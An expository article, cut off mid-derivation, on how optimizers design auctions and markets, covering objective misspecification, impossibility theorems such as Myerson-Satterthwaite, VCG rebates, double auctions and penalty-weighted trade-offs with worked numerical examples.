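# Wrong objectives in auctions, markets and allocation rules designed by AI

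## Auction design as an optimization problem

Auctions, markets and allocation rules determine who gets something scarce and what they pay for it. Governments auction radio spectrum, search engines auction advertising slots beside their results, and large companies choose suppliers by collecting bids. Economists call such a rule a mechanism. It turns participants' reports, usually bids, into an outcome. Its allocation rule determines who gets what, and its payment rule sets how much each participant pays or receives.

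For decades economists designed mechanisms by hand, guessing that a rule would have good properties and then trying to prove it. Since 2002 researchers have also used computers to choose the rules. Somebody writes down a goal and some constraints, and an optimizer (a linear program, a search procedure, a neural network, a language model) returns the rule that scores highest. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti et al., 2025) discusses using neural networks for this job, and its examples of mechanisms include rules for setting taxes and counting votes. Because an optimizer scores rules only by the written goal, a mistake in that goal ends up in the rule, whereas an economist can reject a rule for a reason nobody wrote down.

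### What people want from a mechanism

A participant's valuation is how much money an outcome is worth to them, and only they know it. Their utility is their valuation minus their payment, so a bidder who values a painting at 100 and gets it for 70 has a utility of 30.

An allocation is efficient when it gives the participants the highest possible total value, whatever they pay. Revenue is the sum of the payments that the seller or operator keeps. Operators of markets with both buyers and sellers also care about budget balance. Weak budget balance means the operator never pays out more than it takes in, and strong budget balance means it pays out exactly what it takes in.

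Two further requirements usually enter as constraints. Individual rationality means that no truthful participant loses by taking part. It can hold for every possible combination of reports, or only on average over what the others might report, in which case a participant may sometimes lose. Incentive compatibility means that truthful reporting is a participant's best choice. A mechanism is dominant-strategy incentive compatible if truthful reporting is best whatever the others report, and Bayesian incentive compatible if it is best on average, provided the others report truthfully. The dominant-strategy version is more robust because a bidder doesn't need to guess anything about rivals.

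An auction designer can search among truthful rules only, because a truthful rule can match any outcome of a rule that people game. Myerson (1981) showed why in *Optimal Auction Design*, using what is called the revelation principle. If bidders in an auction shade their bids predictably, the designer can add a layer that asks each bidder for a true value and then submits the shaded bid on the bidder's behalf. Outcomes stay the same, and nobody gains by lying to the layer.

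Theorems show that some combinations of auction design goals are impossible. Even when no theorem rules out a combination, more of one goal often means less of another. This tradeoff can occur even in an auction with one item and two bidders.

### One item, two bidders

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a bidder values the item at v and the best rival bid is b. If v is above b, any bid above b wins and gains the bidder v − b, so bidding less than v only risks losing. If v is below b, winning would cost more than the item is worth. Bidding v is therefore the best choice in every case, and the item goes to whoever values it most.

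Suppose two bidders each have a value drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. On average the higher value is 2/3 and the lower is 1/3, so the auction produces a total value of 2/3, of which the seller collects 1/3. Dütting, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Auctions Through Deep Learning*, use this example to show that the seller can do better with a reserve price, the lowest price at which the seller will sell. With a reserve of 1/2, the highest bidder wins only by bidding at least 1/2, and pays the rival's bid or the reserve, whichever is larger. The reserve works like one more rival bid, so truthful bidding remains the best choice.

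Three things can happen:

- Both values fall below 1/2, with probability 1/4. The seller keeps the item and forgoes a price that would have averaged 1/6.
- One value falls on each side, with probability 1/2. The winner pays 1/2, where the loser's bid would have set a price of 1/4 on average.
- Both values exceed 1/2, with probability 1/4. The reserve changes nothing, and the price averages 2/3.

Expected revenue is 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 2/3 = 5/12, up from 4/12. But a quarter of the time, the item goes unsold and stays with a seller who has no use for it. The table includes a lower reserve of 1/3 for comparison.

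| Reserve price | Expected revenue | Bidders' expected utility, together | Expected total value | Chance of no sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 0.395 | 0.247 | 0.642 | 1/9 |
| 1/2 | 0.417 | 0.167 | 0.583 | 1/4 |

Adding a reserve of 1/2 gives the seller 1/12 more and costs the bidders 1/6, half of what they had without it. Every rule in the table is truthful, and none makes a truthful bidder worse off for taking part. Those constraints therefore give a designer no reason to prefer one rule to another, and the choice depends entirely on the objective.

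Myerson proved that no auction earns more revenue here than one with a reserve of 1/2, and the same method covers a single item with any number of bidders. The auction ranks bidders by a priority score instead of by value. For a value t drawn uniformly between 0 and b, the score is 2t − b. The item goes to the bidder with the highest score if that score is at least the seller's own value for the item. When the seller's value is zero, the lowest value that can win is b/2. When n bidders share the same range, the chance that the item stays unsold is (1/2)ⁿ, so the waste shrinks quickly as bidders join.

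When bidders' values have different ranges, the auction that maximizes revenue can give the item to the bidder who values it less. Suppose one bidder's value lies between 0 and 1 and another's between 0 and 2. If their actual values are 0.8 and 1.2, their scores are 0.6 and 0.4, so the first bidder wins. The stronger bidder is deliberately handicapped to deter them from understating a high value. A bidder who loses despite bidding more may think the software is faulty.

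### Handing the problem to a computer

Myerson had already written auction design as a constrained optimization problem and solved it with pen and paper for one item. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Complexity of Mechanism Design* (2002), proposed that a computer solve such a problem afresh for each setting, an approach now called automated mechanism design. The inputs are:

- the possible outcomes and the participants;
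- for each participant, a list of possible types (a type encodes a set of preferences, such as a valuation), the probability of each, and the utility that each type gets from each outcome;
- an objective, which assigns a number to every combination of types and outcome.

The output is a mechanism, a table that gives an outcome or a lottery over outcomes for every combination of reported types. The table must satisfy one of the two forms of incentive compatibility and have the highest expected value of the objective among the tables that do.

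If lotteries are allowed, this becomes a linear program, a kind of problem for which fast general methods exist. The unknowns are the probabilities p(o | reports) of choosing outcome o after a given set of reports. Truthfulness turns into a long list of inequalities. For every participant i, every true type θ, every false type θ′ and every combination of reports by the others, the dominant-strategy version requires

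Σₒ p(o | θ, others) · uᵢ(θ, o) ≥ Σₒ p(o | θ′, others) · uᵢ(θ, o).

The left side is the participant's expected utility from telling the truth, and the right side is their expected utility from lying. For the Bayesian version, the program averages both sides over the other participants' types. Conitzer and Sandholm also proved that without lotteries the problem is NP-complete, even with two participants and total utility as the objective. This means roughly that no known method solves all large cases quickly.

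Conitzer and Sandholm's 2002 formulation had no payments. Their follow-up, *Automated Mechanism Design for a Self-Interested Designer*, added payments and individual rationality, which made it possible to design auctions. According to Sandholm's overview of this early work, *Automated Mechanism Design*, the software reproduced Myerson's auction even though the theory was not built into it.

The main obstacle is the size of the linear program. Curry and colleagues (2025), surveying two decades of the field, note that the program needs a finite list of types and would be unreasonably large for many problems of interest. Dütting, Feng and colleagues (2019) timed one such program in *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning*, the full version of the work behind the two-bidder example. With two bidders, three items and only five possible values per item, the program had about 100,000 unknowns and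 4 million constraints, and took 69 hours to solve. Partly for this reason, researchers turned to neural networks trained to design auctions.

### Whose objective it is

The formulation leaves the objective open. Conitzer and Sandholm distinguish a benevolent designer, who maximizes the participants' total utility or the utility of the worst-off participant, from a self-interested one, who maximizes the payments received plus any private preference over outcomes. They regard the self-interested designer as usual in electronic commerce. In *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, Novikov (2026) likewise defines the general problem as one in which the designer maximizes "its own criterion", whether revenue or social welfare, subject to the constraints.

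Even a self-interested designer needs to know what participants want, because nobody can be made to pay more than the outcome is worth to them. This constraint, called individual rationality, guarantees only that participants do no worse than if they stayed away, which is little protection when staying away means getting nothing.

Conitzer's thesis chapter *Automated Mechanism Design* shows how much the rule changes when only the objective or a constraint changes. In one example, a divorcing couple owns a painting. An arbitrator can give it to the husband, give it to the wife, put it in a museum under joint ownership, or burn it. Each spouse is mildly attached to the painting with probability 0.8 and strongly attached with probability 0.2. Having it is worth 2 to a mildly attached spouse and 100 to a strongly attached one. Joint ownership is worth half as much, and burning the painting is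 worth −10 to each spouse.

If the solver must maximize the couple's total utility without payments and make truth-telling a dominant strategy, it gives the painting to the husband whatever the spouses report. If the requirement is relaxed to Bayesian incentive compatibility, the outcome depends on the reports. The painting stays in joint ownership when both spouses report mild attachment, which happens 64 percent of the time, and goes to the spouse who reports stronger attachment when their reports differ. When both report strong attachment, the arbitrator burns it. This threat deters exaggeration, and expected total utility rises from 21.6 to about 32.5. If payments are allowed and the solver counts them as a loss to the couple, the dominant-strategy rule never burns the painting. The wife gets it for a payment of 2 whenever she reports strong attachment, and otherwise the husband gets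 it.

The chapter then makes the arbitrator a business that wants the highest payments. The optimal rule now burns the painting when both spouses report mild attachment, the most common case, and the arbitrator compensates them for the loss. Burning it stops a strongly attached spouse from understating their attachment to get a low price. The couple end up no better off than if they had stayed away. The burning is a cruder form of reserve price, and the solver made no error in either case.

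### Objective misspecification

Objective misspecification is a gap between the goal an optimizer is given and what its designers, or the people its rule affects, want. Maximizing payments matched what the arbitrator wanted but was far from what the couple would want. Whether an objective is misspecified therefore depends on whose wishes are the standard, and disputes about a mechanism are often about whose wishes to use.

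*Expectation Alignment* (2024), a paper on how people specify goals for artificial agents, calls a reward function misspecified when the behavior an agent derives from it fails the user's expectations. This test suits mechanisms well because it is based on results rather than wording, and few people can foresee an objective's results by reading it. But it covers only the user's expectations, and a mechanism always affects other people too. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a review of learned voting rules and auctions, warn that objectives "may encode unintended normative commitments".

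Misspecification takes four forms here. Three closely resemble the types of faulty reward described in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), a study that trained agents on a proxy reward and then scored them on the true one. Those types are misweighting (the right concerns with the wrong relative importance), ontological errors (a different quantity standing in for the same concept) and errors of scope (measurement over too small a domain). The two-bidder auction is simple enough to show all four forms numerically.

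**Weights that do not express the intended trade-off.** Suppose a public agency wants to treat the seller and bidders equally, and tells the optimizer to maximize half of revenue plus half of total value. Total value already includes revenue, so this objective counts a dollar kept by the seller in full and a dollar of bidder utility at half. With weight w on revenue and 1 − w on total value, and two bidders whose values are independent and uniform on [0, 1], the best reserve price is w/(1 + w). Equal weights give a reserve of 1/3, which leaves the item unsold one time in nine. Equal treatment would require no reserve.

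A sales manager who wants revenue might track a flawed measure of it, the average price of items sold. This average keeps rising with the reserve, even when revenue falls. Raising the reserve from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the average sale price from 0.56 to about 0.90, but it cuts expected revenue from 0.417 to 0.171 because the item then goes unsold four times in five. At modest reserves, average price and revenue rise together, so a manager comparing a few cautious settings would not notice the problem. An optimizer maximizing average price would choose the highest reserve available. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes the same effect in language models trained on human preferences. It writes the learned reward as α times true acceptability plus (1 − α) times a spurious feature, and shows that optimizing this mixture pushes a model toward high-reward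 outputs, whether or not people would find them acceptable.

An optimized auction can ignore a goal that its designer left out. The solver that always awarded the painting to the husband could have favored the wife and done equally well on its objective. According to the thesis chapter, the solver did not look for the fairest rule because fairness was not in the objective. Myerson gives a less obvious example, in which two bidders each have a value of 10 or 100 and their values are usually the same. The revenue-maximizing auction charges a bidder who reports 10 a fee of 30, with nothing in return, whenever the other reports 100, and it pays both bidders when both report 10. These sums cancel on average for a truthful bidder, so the auction satisfies the weaker version of individual rationality, and expected revenue is 70. A seller who finds these payments absurd has to add a constraint against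 them. Requiring that the seller never pay a bidder also removes the fee, and revenue drops only to 66⅔. But this reveals a second omitted goal, selling to a bidder who values the item most, because the new optimum keeps the item whenever both values are low, while the original auction always sold it to such a bidder.

An objective such as expected revenue is an average over assumed bidders, so even a correctly stated objective can lead to the wrong rule if the assumptions are wrong. If the seller believes that values run from 0 to 1 but they actually run from 0 to 1/2, the reserve of 1/2 blocks practically every sale. A plain second-price auction would have earned 1/6 on average, and the right reserve, 1/4, would have earned 5/24. Some economists conclude that a mechanism should not rely on assumed probabilities at all. Sandholm replies that a large company buying from established suppliers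 knows a good deal about their costs and would be silly to ignore it, and that revenue-maximizing auctions need such information.

Myerson warned that "garbage-in, garbage-out" applies to his 1981 result, and observed that the effect depends on which input is wrong. If the seller misjudges how bidders' values are distributed, the auction stays truthful and individually rational, and the seller only earns less than was possible. But bidders may have reason to lie if the seller misjudges how they would revise their own estimates on learning what rivals think the item is worth.

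## Which goals no rule can meet together

Designers usually want a mechanism to be efficient, truthful and voluntary, and to pay for itself, but in many settings no mechanism can meet all four goals. The theorems that prove this cover every possible rule, so they apply to rules found by an optimizer as well as to those designed by an economist. The theorems also depend on conditions, and giving up one of them often allows a workable rule but leaves someone worse off.

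### The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, or VCG, is efficient and makes truthful reporting a dominant strategy. It chooses the allocation with the highest total reported value. Each participant pays for the loss they cause the others, which is the total value the others could have had without that participant, minus the total value the others actually get.

Suppose three bidders value one item at 4, 3 and 2. The bidder with value 4 wins. This reduces the others' total value from 3 to 0, so the winner pays 3. The losers pay nothing because their presence doesn't reduce the value anyone else gets. With one item, VCG is therefore the second-price auction. The same method works for many items at once, or for a decision such as whether to build a bridge.

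Truthful reporting is best for participant i, whose utility is W − W₋ᵢ, where W is the total value of the chosen allocation and W₋ᵢ is the highest total value available without i. Participant i's report cannot change W₋ᵢ, so i wants W, counted with i's true valuation, to be as large as possible. The mechanism maximizes this value when i reports truthfully. In an ordinary auction W is never below W₋ᵢ, so no truthful bidder loses by taking part.

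The argument still holds if another charge hᵢ replaces W₋ᵢ, as long as hᵢ depends only on what the others report. Economists call the resulting rules Groves mechanisms. They are all efficient and truthful, and differ only in how much money they collect.

### Efficiency, truthfulness and a balanced budget

Green and Laffont (1977) and Holmström (1979) proved the converse. In the version used in *The Fiscal Limits of Efficient Trade* (Le, Hämäläinen and Barilla, 2026), if valuations can lie anywhere in an interval, every efficient and dominant-strategy truthful mechanism is a Groves mechanism. The designer can then choose only the charges.

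That freedom is usually too small to balance the budget exactly. With n participants, total payments equal the sum of the charges minus (n − 1)W. Strong budget balance requires this total to be zero for every combination of values, so the charges must add up to (n − 1)W. But each participant's charge ignores that participant's own report, and W usually cannot be written as a sum of terms that each leave out one report.

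Two bidders and one item are enough to show it. Here W is the higher of the two values, so balance requires

h₁(v₂) + h₂(v₁) = max(v₁, v₂).

The left side has the same total over the value pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) as over (0, 1) and (1, 0), because both sums contain the same four numbers. But the right side gives 0 + 1 = 1 for the first sum and 1 + 1 = 2 for the second, which is a contradiction. A similar calculation rules out exact balance for one item and any number of bidders. The argument does not use individual rationality, so forcing everyone to take part would not help.

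The leftover money matters little in an auction with a seller, because it is the seller's revenue. It matters when there is no seller, as when airlines divide take-off slots among themselves, an example given in *Undominated Groves Mechanisms* (Guo, Markakis and colleagues, 2012). Whatever the airlines pay is lost to the group, so even an efficient allocation can leave them with little of its value.

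### What rebates can return

The payment can be handed back to the bidders, but each bidder's rebate must depend only on other people's bids. If the three bidders above each got a third of the payment of 3, the bidder with value 3 could raise the price, and so the rebate, by bidding higher. The Bailey-Cavallo rule gives each of n bidders 1/n of the second-highest bid among the others. In a lecture on the subject, Guo (2009) works through the same three values. The bidders with values 4 and 3 each get back 2/3, and the bidder with value 2 gets back 1. The remaining 2/3, or 22 percent of the payment, is lost.

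Guo and Conitzer (2009), in *Worst-case optimal redistribution of VCG payments in multi-unit auctions*, looked for the rebates that waste the least in the worst case. They made each rebate a weighted sum of the other bids and let a linear program choose the weights, subject to the constraints that no rebate is negative and the rebates never exceed the money collected. For a single item, the share of the payment lost in the worst case is:

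| Bidders | Bailey-Cavallo | Best possible |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40% | 27% |
| 10 | 20% | 1.8% |
| 15 | 13% | 0.085% |

The last column gives a limit for all deterministic rebate rules that keep VCG's allocation and truthfulness, treat bidders alike and never run a deficit, including rules whose rebates are not weighted sums. The conflict is therefore expensive with five bidders but hardly matters with 15.

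Rebates also have some limits that adding bidders does not remove. If a second unit can be worth more to a bidder than the first, as when two items are useful only together, no rule can guarantee to return any share of the payments, so plain VCG is already optimal in the worst case. For a public project whose participants would share the cost equally, Guo and colleagues showed that no other Groves mechanism that never runs a deficit can leave the group better off than VCG in some cases without leaving it worse off in others.

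Giving up a little efficiency can leave the participants better off overall. Suppose the group excludes one of the three bidders at random, runs a second-price auction between the other two and gives the proceeds to the excluded bidder. Nobody gains by lying, and no money leaves the group. One time in three, the lottery excludes the bidder with value 4, and the item goes to someone who values it less. Even so, the three bidders' total utility averages 3.67, against 3.33 under the efficient auction with Bailey-Cavallo rebates. A designer who cares about the participants' welfare but tells an optimizer to find an efficient allocation is therefore asking for the one of these two rules that leaves them worse off.

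### One buyer and one seller

VCG collects too much money in an auction, but usually too little in a market with sellers as well as buyers. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that this shortfall is not specific to VCG. They considered one seller with an item and one potential buyer, whose valuations are independent and can each fall anywhere in an interval. If the two intervals overlap, no mechanism is efficient, Bayesian incentive compatible and individually rational unless an outsider puts in money. This is true even if individual rationality need hold only on average, for traders who know their own valuation but not the other's, which economists call interim participation.

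A buyer values an item at v and its seller values it at c, where v and c are independent and uniform on [0, 1]. Efficiency requires them to trade whenever v exceeds c. Under VCG, the buyer pays c, because without the buyer the seller would have kept an item worth c. The seller receives v, because without the seller the buyer would have gone without an item worth v. Each trade therefore costs the operator v − c, which is the entire gain from trade. Trade happens half the time with an average gain of 1/3, so the expected deficit is 1/6.

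Could cleverer payments cost less? Under any efficient rule, a buyer with value v trades with probability v, the chance that the seller's cost is lower. Let U(v) be that buyer's expected utility. A buyer whose value is slightly higher, v + ε, can always report v. This buyer then gets everything the buyer with value v gets, plus an extra ε whenever they trade. Truthfulness therefore requires

U(v + ε) ≥ U(v) + εv.

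Applying the same reasoning to a buyer who exaggerates gives a matching upper limit, so U must rise at rate v, and U(v) = U(0) + v²/2. Participation is voluntary, so U(0) is at least zero, and the buyer's utility averages at least 1/6. By symmetry, a seller with cost c expects utility of at least (1 − c)²/2, which also averages 1/6.

The traders must therefore receive a total of at least 1/3 on average, but their trade creates only 1/6, so an outsider has to supply the other 1/6. This holds for any payments, because the allocation alone determines how fast each trader's utility must rise. More generally, if the buyer's value has distribution F and the seller's cost has distribution G, the smallest average subsidy is the integral of (1 − F(p))G(p) over all prices p.

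*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) presents the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem alongside an earlier finding by Chatterjee and Samuelson that some worthwhile trades don't happen when a buyer and a seller bid strategically. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no change to the bargaining rules would recover all of those trades.

The impossibility depends on these conditions, though. If every possible buyer values the item more than any possible seller does, a fixed price between the two ranges is efficient and truthful and needs no subsidy. A fixed price can also work when there are gaps between the possible valuations. Myerson and Satterthwaite give the example of a seller whose cost is 1 or 4 and a buyer whose value is 0 or 3, each with probability 1/2. A price of 2, with trade only if both accept, meets every goal. But if the cost could fall anywhere from 1 to 4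 and the value anywhere from 0 to 3, no rule can meet every goal, however unlikely the values in between. For example, a seller with cost 2.2 and a buyer with value 2.6 should trade, but the seller would refuse a price of 2.

The proof also assumes that an extra dollar matters equally to traders whatever they own or risk. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that efficient trade becomes possible when traders are averse enough to risk, or when their wealth affects their willingness to pay strongly enough. They argue that realistic levels of risk aversion can be enough. This result is probably the most serious challenge to the theorem's practical reach, though a designer would need to know how the traders feel about risk to use it.

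### A smaller worst case

In the uniform example, VCG loses an average of 1/6 for each buyer and seller it brings together, whether or not they trade, but it loses 1 when the buyer's value is 1 and the seller's cost is 0. A public agency might accept the average loss and still be unable to pay the largest one. Le and colleagues asked how far a designer can reduce the worst-case loss while keeping efficiency, dominant-strategy truthfulness and interim participation. In this example, it can be reduced to 1/4.

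The rule adds two adjustments to the VCG payments. If the buyer reports a value v and the seller reports a cost c, the buyer pays an extra max(½ − c, 0) − ⅛ and the seller pays an extra max(v − ½, 0) − ⅛. Each adjustment depends only on the other trader's report, so honesty remains the best choice. Each also averages zero, so taking part still looks worthwhile in advance, and the average deficit stays at 1/6. When v = 1 and c = 0, both traders pay an extra 3/8 and the deficit drops from 1 to 1/4. When v = 0 and c = 1, no trade takes place and the operator pays each trader 1/8.

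No other rule of this kind can guarantee a deficit below 1/4. Suppose the two valuations always sum to 1, so that c = 1 − v. Each is still uniform on its own, so charges that depend on only one report have the same averages as before, and the participation requirement keeps those averages from rising above zero. But the average gain from trade is now 1/4. Since the charges cover none of it on average, some pair of valuations must produce a deficit of at least 1/4.

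Risk moves from the operator to the traders. For example, a buyer with value 0.1 who meets a seller with cost 0.2 does not trade but still pays 0.175. If the designer requires that no truthful trader lose, whatever the other trader reports, Le and colleagues find that VCG is essentially the only option, and the operator's worst-case loss returns to 1.

Once a market has more traders, exact optimization improves little on simple charges. With two buyers and one seller, all with uniformly distributed values, the lowest possible ceiling on the deficit is about 0.2398, and the charges that achieve it follow a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. Much simpler charges keep the deficit below 0.25.

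### Burning money

Weak budget balance allows the buyer to pay more than the seller receives. If the operator's income does not count, the difference is lost, and economists call it burned money. With Bayesian truthfulness and independent valuations, burning money is pure waste, because any rule that does it has a counterpart that trades in the same cases, burns nothing and leaves the traders at least as well off.

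*The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade* (Babaioff, Nisan and Shaulker, November 2026) shows that a dominant-strategy truthful rule that must also balance the budget exactly can only post a price, possibly a random one, that the traders take or leave. No single price lets both a seller with cost 0 trade with a buyer with value 0.49 and a seller with cost 0.51 trade with a buyer with value 1.

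A rule that burns money but uses no randomness cannot let both pairs trade either. If it did, it would also have to allow trade when the cost is 0 and the value is 1. The buyer would then pay at most 0.49, since that price is available with the same seller, but the seller would have to receive at least 0.51, so the operator would have to cover the difference.

A randomized rule can avoid this problem. Suppose the rule trades with probability 0.98 at the two narrow pairs and with certainty at the wide one. The extra 2 percent chance of trade at the wide pair brings in just enough to cover the gap between 0.49 and 0.51. By chaining many such steps, Babaioff and colleagues built rules that trade more than half the time at each of a long series of pairs that no single price could serve. In specially constructed markets, both traders do better than under any posted price, by a factor that can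 be arbitrarily large.

But the same paper shows that no dominant-strategy truthful rule without a subsidy, even one that burns money, can guarantee a fixed share of the efficient gains from trade in every market. To trade often when the gains are small, a rule must trade even more often when they are larger, and after enough steps the required probability of trade exceeds 1.

How well posted prices perform depends on the measure. When valuations are independent, a well-chosen posted price always achieves about 74 percent of the highest possible total value, because total value includes what the item is worth to a seller who keeps it. But posted prices guarantee no minimum share of the gains from trade. An optimizer judged on total value could therefore score well in a market where hardly anyone trades.

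### Ways out and their price

The most direct way to resolve the conflict is to let some worthwhile trades fail. With uniform valuations, the best rule that balances the budget allows a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 1/4. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proved that, for any distributions of values and costs, the best such rule preserves at least half of the gains from trade that a fully efficient rule would achieve.

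Another option is to relax the participation requirement. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet designed Bayesian truthful mechanisms that are efficient and need no subsidy, but a trader who already knows their own valuation may expect to lose by taking part. Relaxing truthfulness to the Bayesian version is not enough on its own, because the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem already uses that weaker version.

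If traders commit before they learn their valuations, the uniform example can be solved even with dominant-strategy truthfulness. By the formula of Le and colleagues, the operator can then guarantee itself a surplus of 1/12. But once traders learn their valuations, a buyer with value v has an expected utility of v²/2 − 1/6, which is negative when v is below about 0.58. More than half of all buyers would therefore leave if they could. A contract might keep them from leaving, but on a website they could just close the page.

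Who owns the item at the start also matters. Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer (1987) worked out when partners can divide a jointly owned asset efficiently. Suppose two partners own half each and have independent, uniform valuations. Giving the asset to the partner who values it more creates an average gain of 1/6, as before. But a partner with a middling valuation could now end up either buying or selling, and so gains less by exaggerating in one direction. By the same utility calculation, truthfulness requires the partners to receive only 1/12 between them, which leaves 1/12 to spare. With uniform valuations, efficient division works without a subsidy as long as the smaller share is at least about 21 percent. Below that it needs a subsidy again, and a share of zero gives the original problem of a buyer and a seller.

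*Efficient Bilateral Trade* lists several results showing that trade approaches efficiency as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow. A designer who insists on full efficiency and truthfulness must still pay a subsidy, even in large markets. In the uniform case with equal numbers of buyers and sellers, the total subsidy approaches about 1/4, but the gains from trade keep growing, so the subsidy per trade goes to zero.

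McAfee's double auction (1992) needs no subsidy. *SBBA* (Segal-Halevi, Hassidim and Aumann, 2016) describes how it works. The operator ranks buyers from the highest value down and sellers from the lowest cost up, and counts the k pairs in which the buyer's value is at least the seller's cost. It then averages the value and cost of the next pair, which should not trade. If this average lies between the cost and value of the k-th pair, it becomes the price and all k pairs trade. Otherwise the k-th pair drops out, the remaining buyers pay the dropped buyer's value, and the remaining sellers receive the dropped seller's cost. Traders cannot improve their price by lying, because people who do not trade set it.

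If buyers have values of 10, 8, 6 and 3 and sellers have costs of 1, 4, 5 and 11, three trades are worthwhile, with a total gain of 14. The fourth buyer's value and the fourth seller's cost average 7. This is outside the range from the third seller's cost of 5 to the third buyer's value of 6, so the third pair does not trade. The two remaining buyers each pay 6, and the two remaining sellers each receive 5.

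| Rule | Trades | Total gain | Operator's share | Traders' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 3 | 14 | −3 | 17 |
| McAfee | 2 | 13 | 2 | 11 |
| SBBA (average) | 2 | 11.33 | 0 | 11.33 |

McAfee's rule loses at most a fraction 1/k of the gains from trade, where k is the number of trades that an efficient allocation would make. With one buyer and one seller, k is at most 1 and the rule cancels the only possible trade, as the theorem would suggest for a method this simple.

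The guarantee includes money that the operator keeps, which can be nearly all of the gain from trade. Segal-Halevi and colleagues describe a market in which almost every buyer has the same high value and almost every seller has a cost of zero, while the pair that drops out has a slightly lower value and a slightly higher cost. Buyers then pay close to their full value and sellers receive next to nothing. Their variant, SBBA, uses a single price, so the budget balances exactly. When one seller too many wants to trade, it excludes one by lottery. The total gain in the table is lower because the lottery may exclude a seller with a low cost, but the traders keep slightly more than under McAfee's rule.

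### Rules without money

Elections, school admissions and committee decisions usually don't allow payments, which makes truthfulness harder to achieve. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem covers deterministic rules that pick one winner from voters' rankings. If at least three options can win and voters may hold any ranking, the only truthful rules of this kind are dictatorships, in which the same voter's favorite always wins.

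The reason is a cycle that needs three options. A group is decisive for A over B if B cannot win whenever everyone in the group ranks A above B. Under a truthful rule, all voters together are decisive for any pair. Suppose a decisive group is split in two, and one half ranks the options A, B, C, the other half ranks them C, A, B, and everyone outside the group ranks them B, C, A. B cannot win, because the whole group prefers A to it. If A wins, it beats C with the support of only the first half. If C wins, it beats B with the support of only the second half. A truthful rule must treat the same set of supporters the same way every time, so one of the halves is decisive on its own. Repeating the split eventually leaves a single decisive voter.

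The cycle cannot arise with only two options, and majority voting is then truthful. It also cannot arise when the options lie on a line and every voter prefers options nearer to their favorite; choosing the median favorite is then truthful. Drawing one ballot at random is also truthful, but it can elect someone nearly everyone dislikes. Asking voters for scores instead of rankings does not help, because a more general theorem by Gibbard also covers rules based on scores. Adding payments helps because everyone prefers paying less to paying more, which excludes many of the rankings the theorem relies on.

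### What an optimizer can still do

Where the Myerson-Satterthwaite conditions hold, no rule for two-person trade can be efficient, truthful, voluntary and unsubsidized at once. A larger neural network or a longer search therefore cannot find one. More data cannot help either, because the result holds even when the designer knows exactly how valuations are distributed, and a real data set can only approximate that knowledge.

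Data still help in choosing among the rules that do exist. *Efficient Two-Sided Markets with Limited Information* (Dütting, Fusco and colleagues, 2020) proved that no truthful, voluntary rule without a deficit can guarantee any fixed share of the highest total value if nothing is known about valuations, which may be arbitrarily large. A single past valuation from the seller is enough to guarantee half of that value on average. For a broker who wants profit, *Nearly Tight Regret Bounds for Profit Maximization in Bilateral Trade* (Di Gregorio, Dütting and colleagues, 2025) found that roughly 1/ε² past pairs of valuations are necessary and sufficient to come within ε of the profit of the best truthful rule.

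A designer can also choose in advance which goal to relax. *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models* (2025) uses language models to search for VCG rebates. It requires truthfulness, individual rationality and no deficit, and seeks a budget as close to balance as possible. That problem has a solution, though the budget may not balance exactly.

If the designer instead makes every goal a strict constraint, a correct solver will report that no rule qualifies. A solver that only penalizes violations will always return a rule, and the size of the penalties determines which goal that rule breaks. Automated mechanism design often works from a short list of possible valuations, which can hide the conflict. In the example with costs of 1 or 4 and values of 0 or 3, there is a rule that meets every goal, but it fails when a seller has a cost of 2.2.

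## How penalty weights choose between the goals

An optimizer that only penalizes violations combines the conflicting goals into one score. It takes one goal as the objective and, for each violated requirement, subtracts a penalty multiplied by a penalty weight. In a market with one buyer and one seller, a short calculation gives the best rule for each weight.

### One buyer, one seller and one weight

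As before, the buyer's value v and the seller's cost c are independent and uniform on [0, 1]. Each rule considered here allows a trade when v − c is at least a threshold t. The buyer pays c + t, the lowest value at which they would have traded. The seller receives v − t, the highest cost at which they would have traded. Traders cannot improve their price by lying, so truthful reporting is a dominant strategy, and no truthful trader loses money. With t = 0, the rule is VCG.

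On each trade the operator pays out v − t and takes in c + t, so it loses v − c − 2t. It makes money when the gain from a trade is between t and 2t, and loses money when the gain is larger. Raising the threshold improves the budget but also stops worthwhile trades.

A gain of g has probability density 1 − g, so the expected gains from trade are

G = ∫ₜ¹ g(1 − g) dg = 1/6 − t²/2 + t³/3.

A trade happens with probability (1 − t)²/2. The operator's expected deficit is G minus 2t for each trade:

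D = G − t(1 − t)².

Suppose the designer asks for the rule that maximizes G − λD, where λ is the penalty weight. The derivative with respect to t is (1 − t)(λ − (1 + 2λ)t), so the best threshold is

t = λ/(1 + 2λ).

| Penalty weight λ | Threshold t | Chance of trade | Gains from trade | Operator's budget | Traders' utility, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 1/6 (0.167) | deficit of 1/6 (0.167) | 0.333 |
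| 1/4 | 1/6 | 0.347 | 0.154 | deficit of 0.039 | 0.193 |
| 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.281 | 9/64 (0.141) | balanced | 0.141 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0.222 | 10/81 (0.123) | surplus of 2/81 (0.025) | 0.099 |
| Very large | 1/2 | 0.125 | 1/12 (0.083) | surplus of 1/24 (0.042) | 0.042 |

A wider search would not find anything better for this objective, even among rules that are only Bayesian truthful. Myerson's priority scores show why. Averaged over all reports, the operator can collect at most 2v − 1 from the buyer for a trade and must pay the seller at least 2c. Each trade therefore adds at most

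(v − c) + λ(2v − 1 − 2c) = (1 + 2λ)(v − c) − λ

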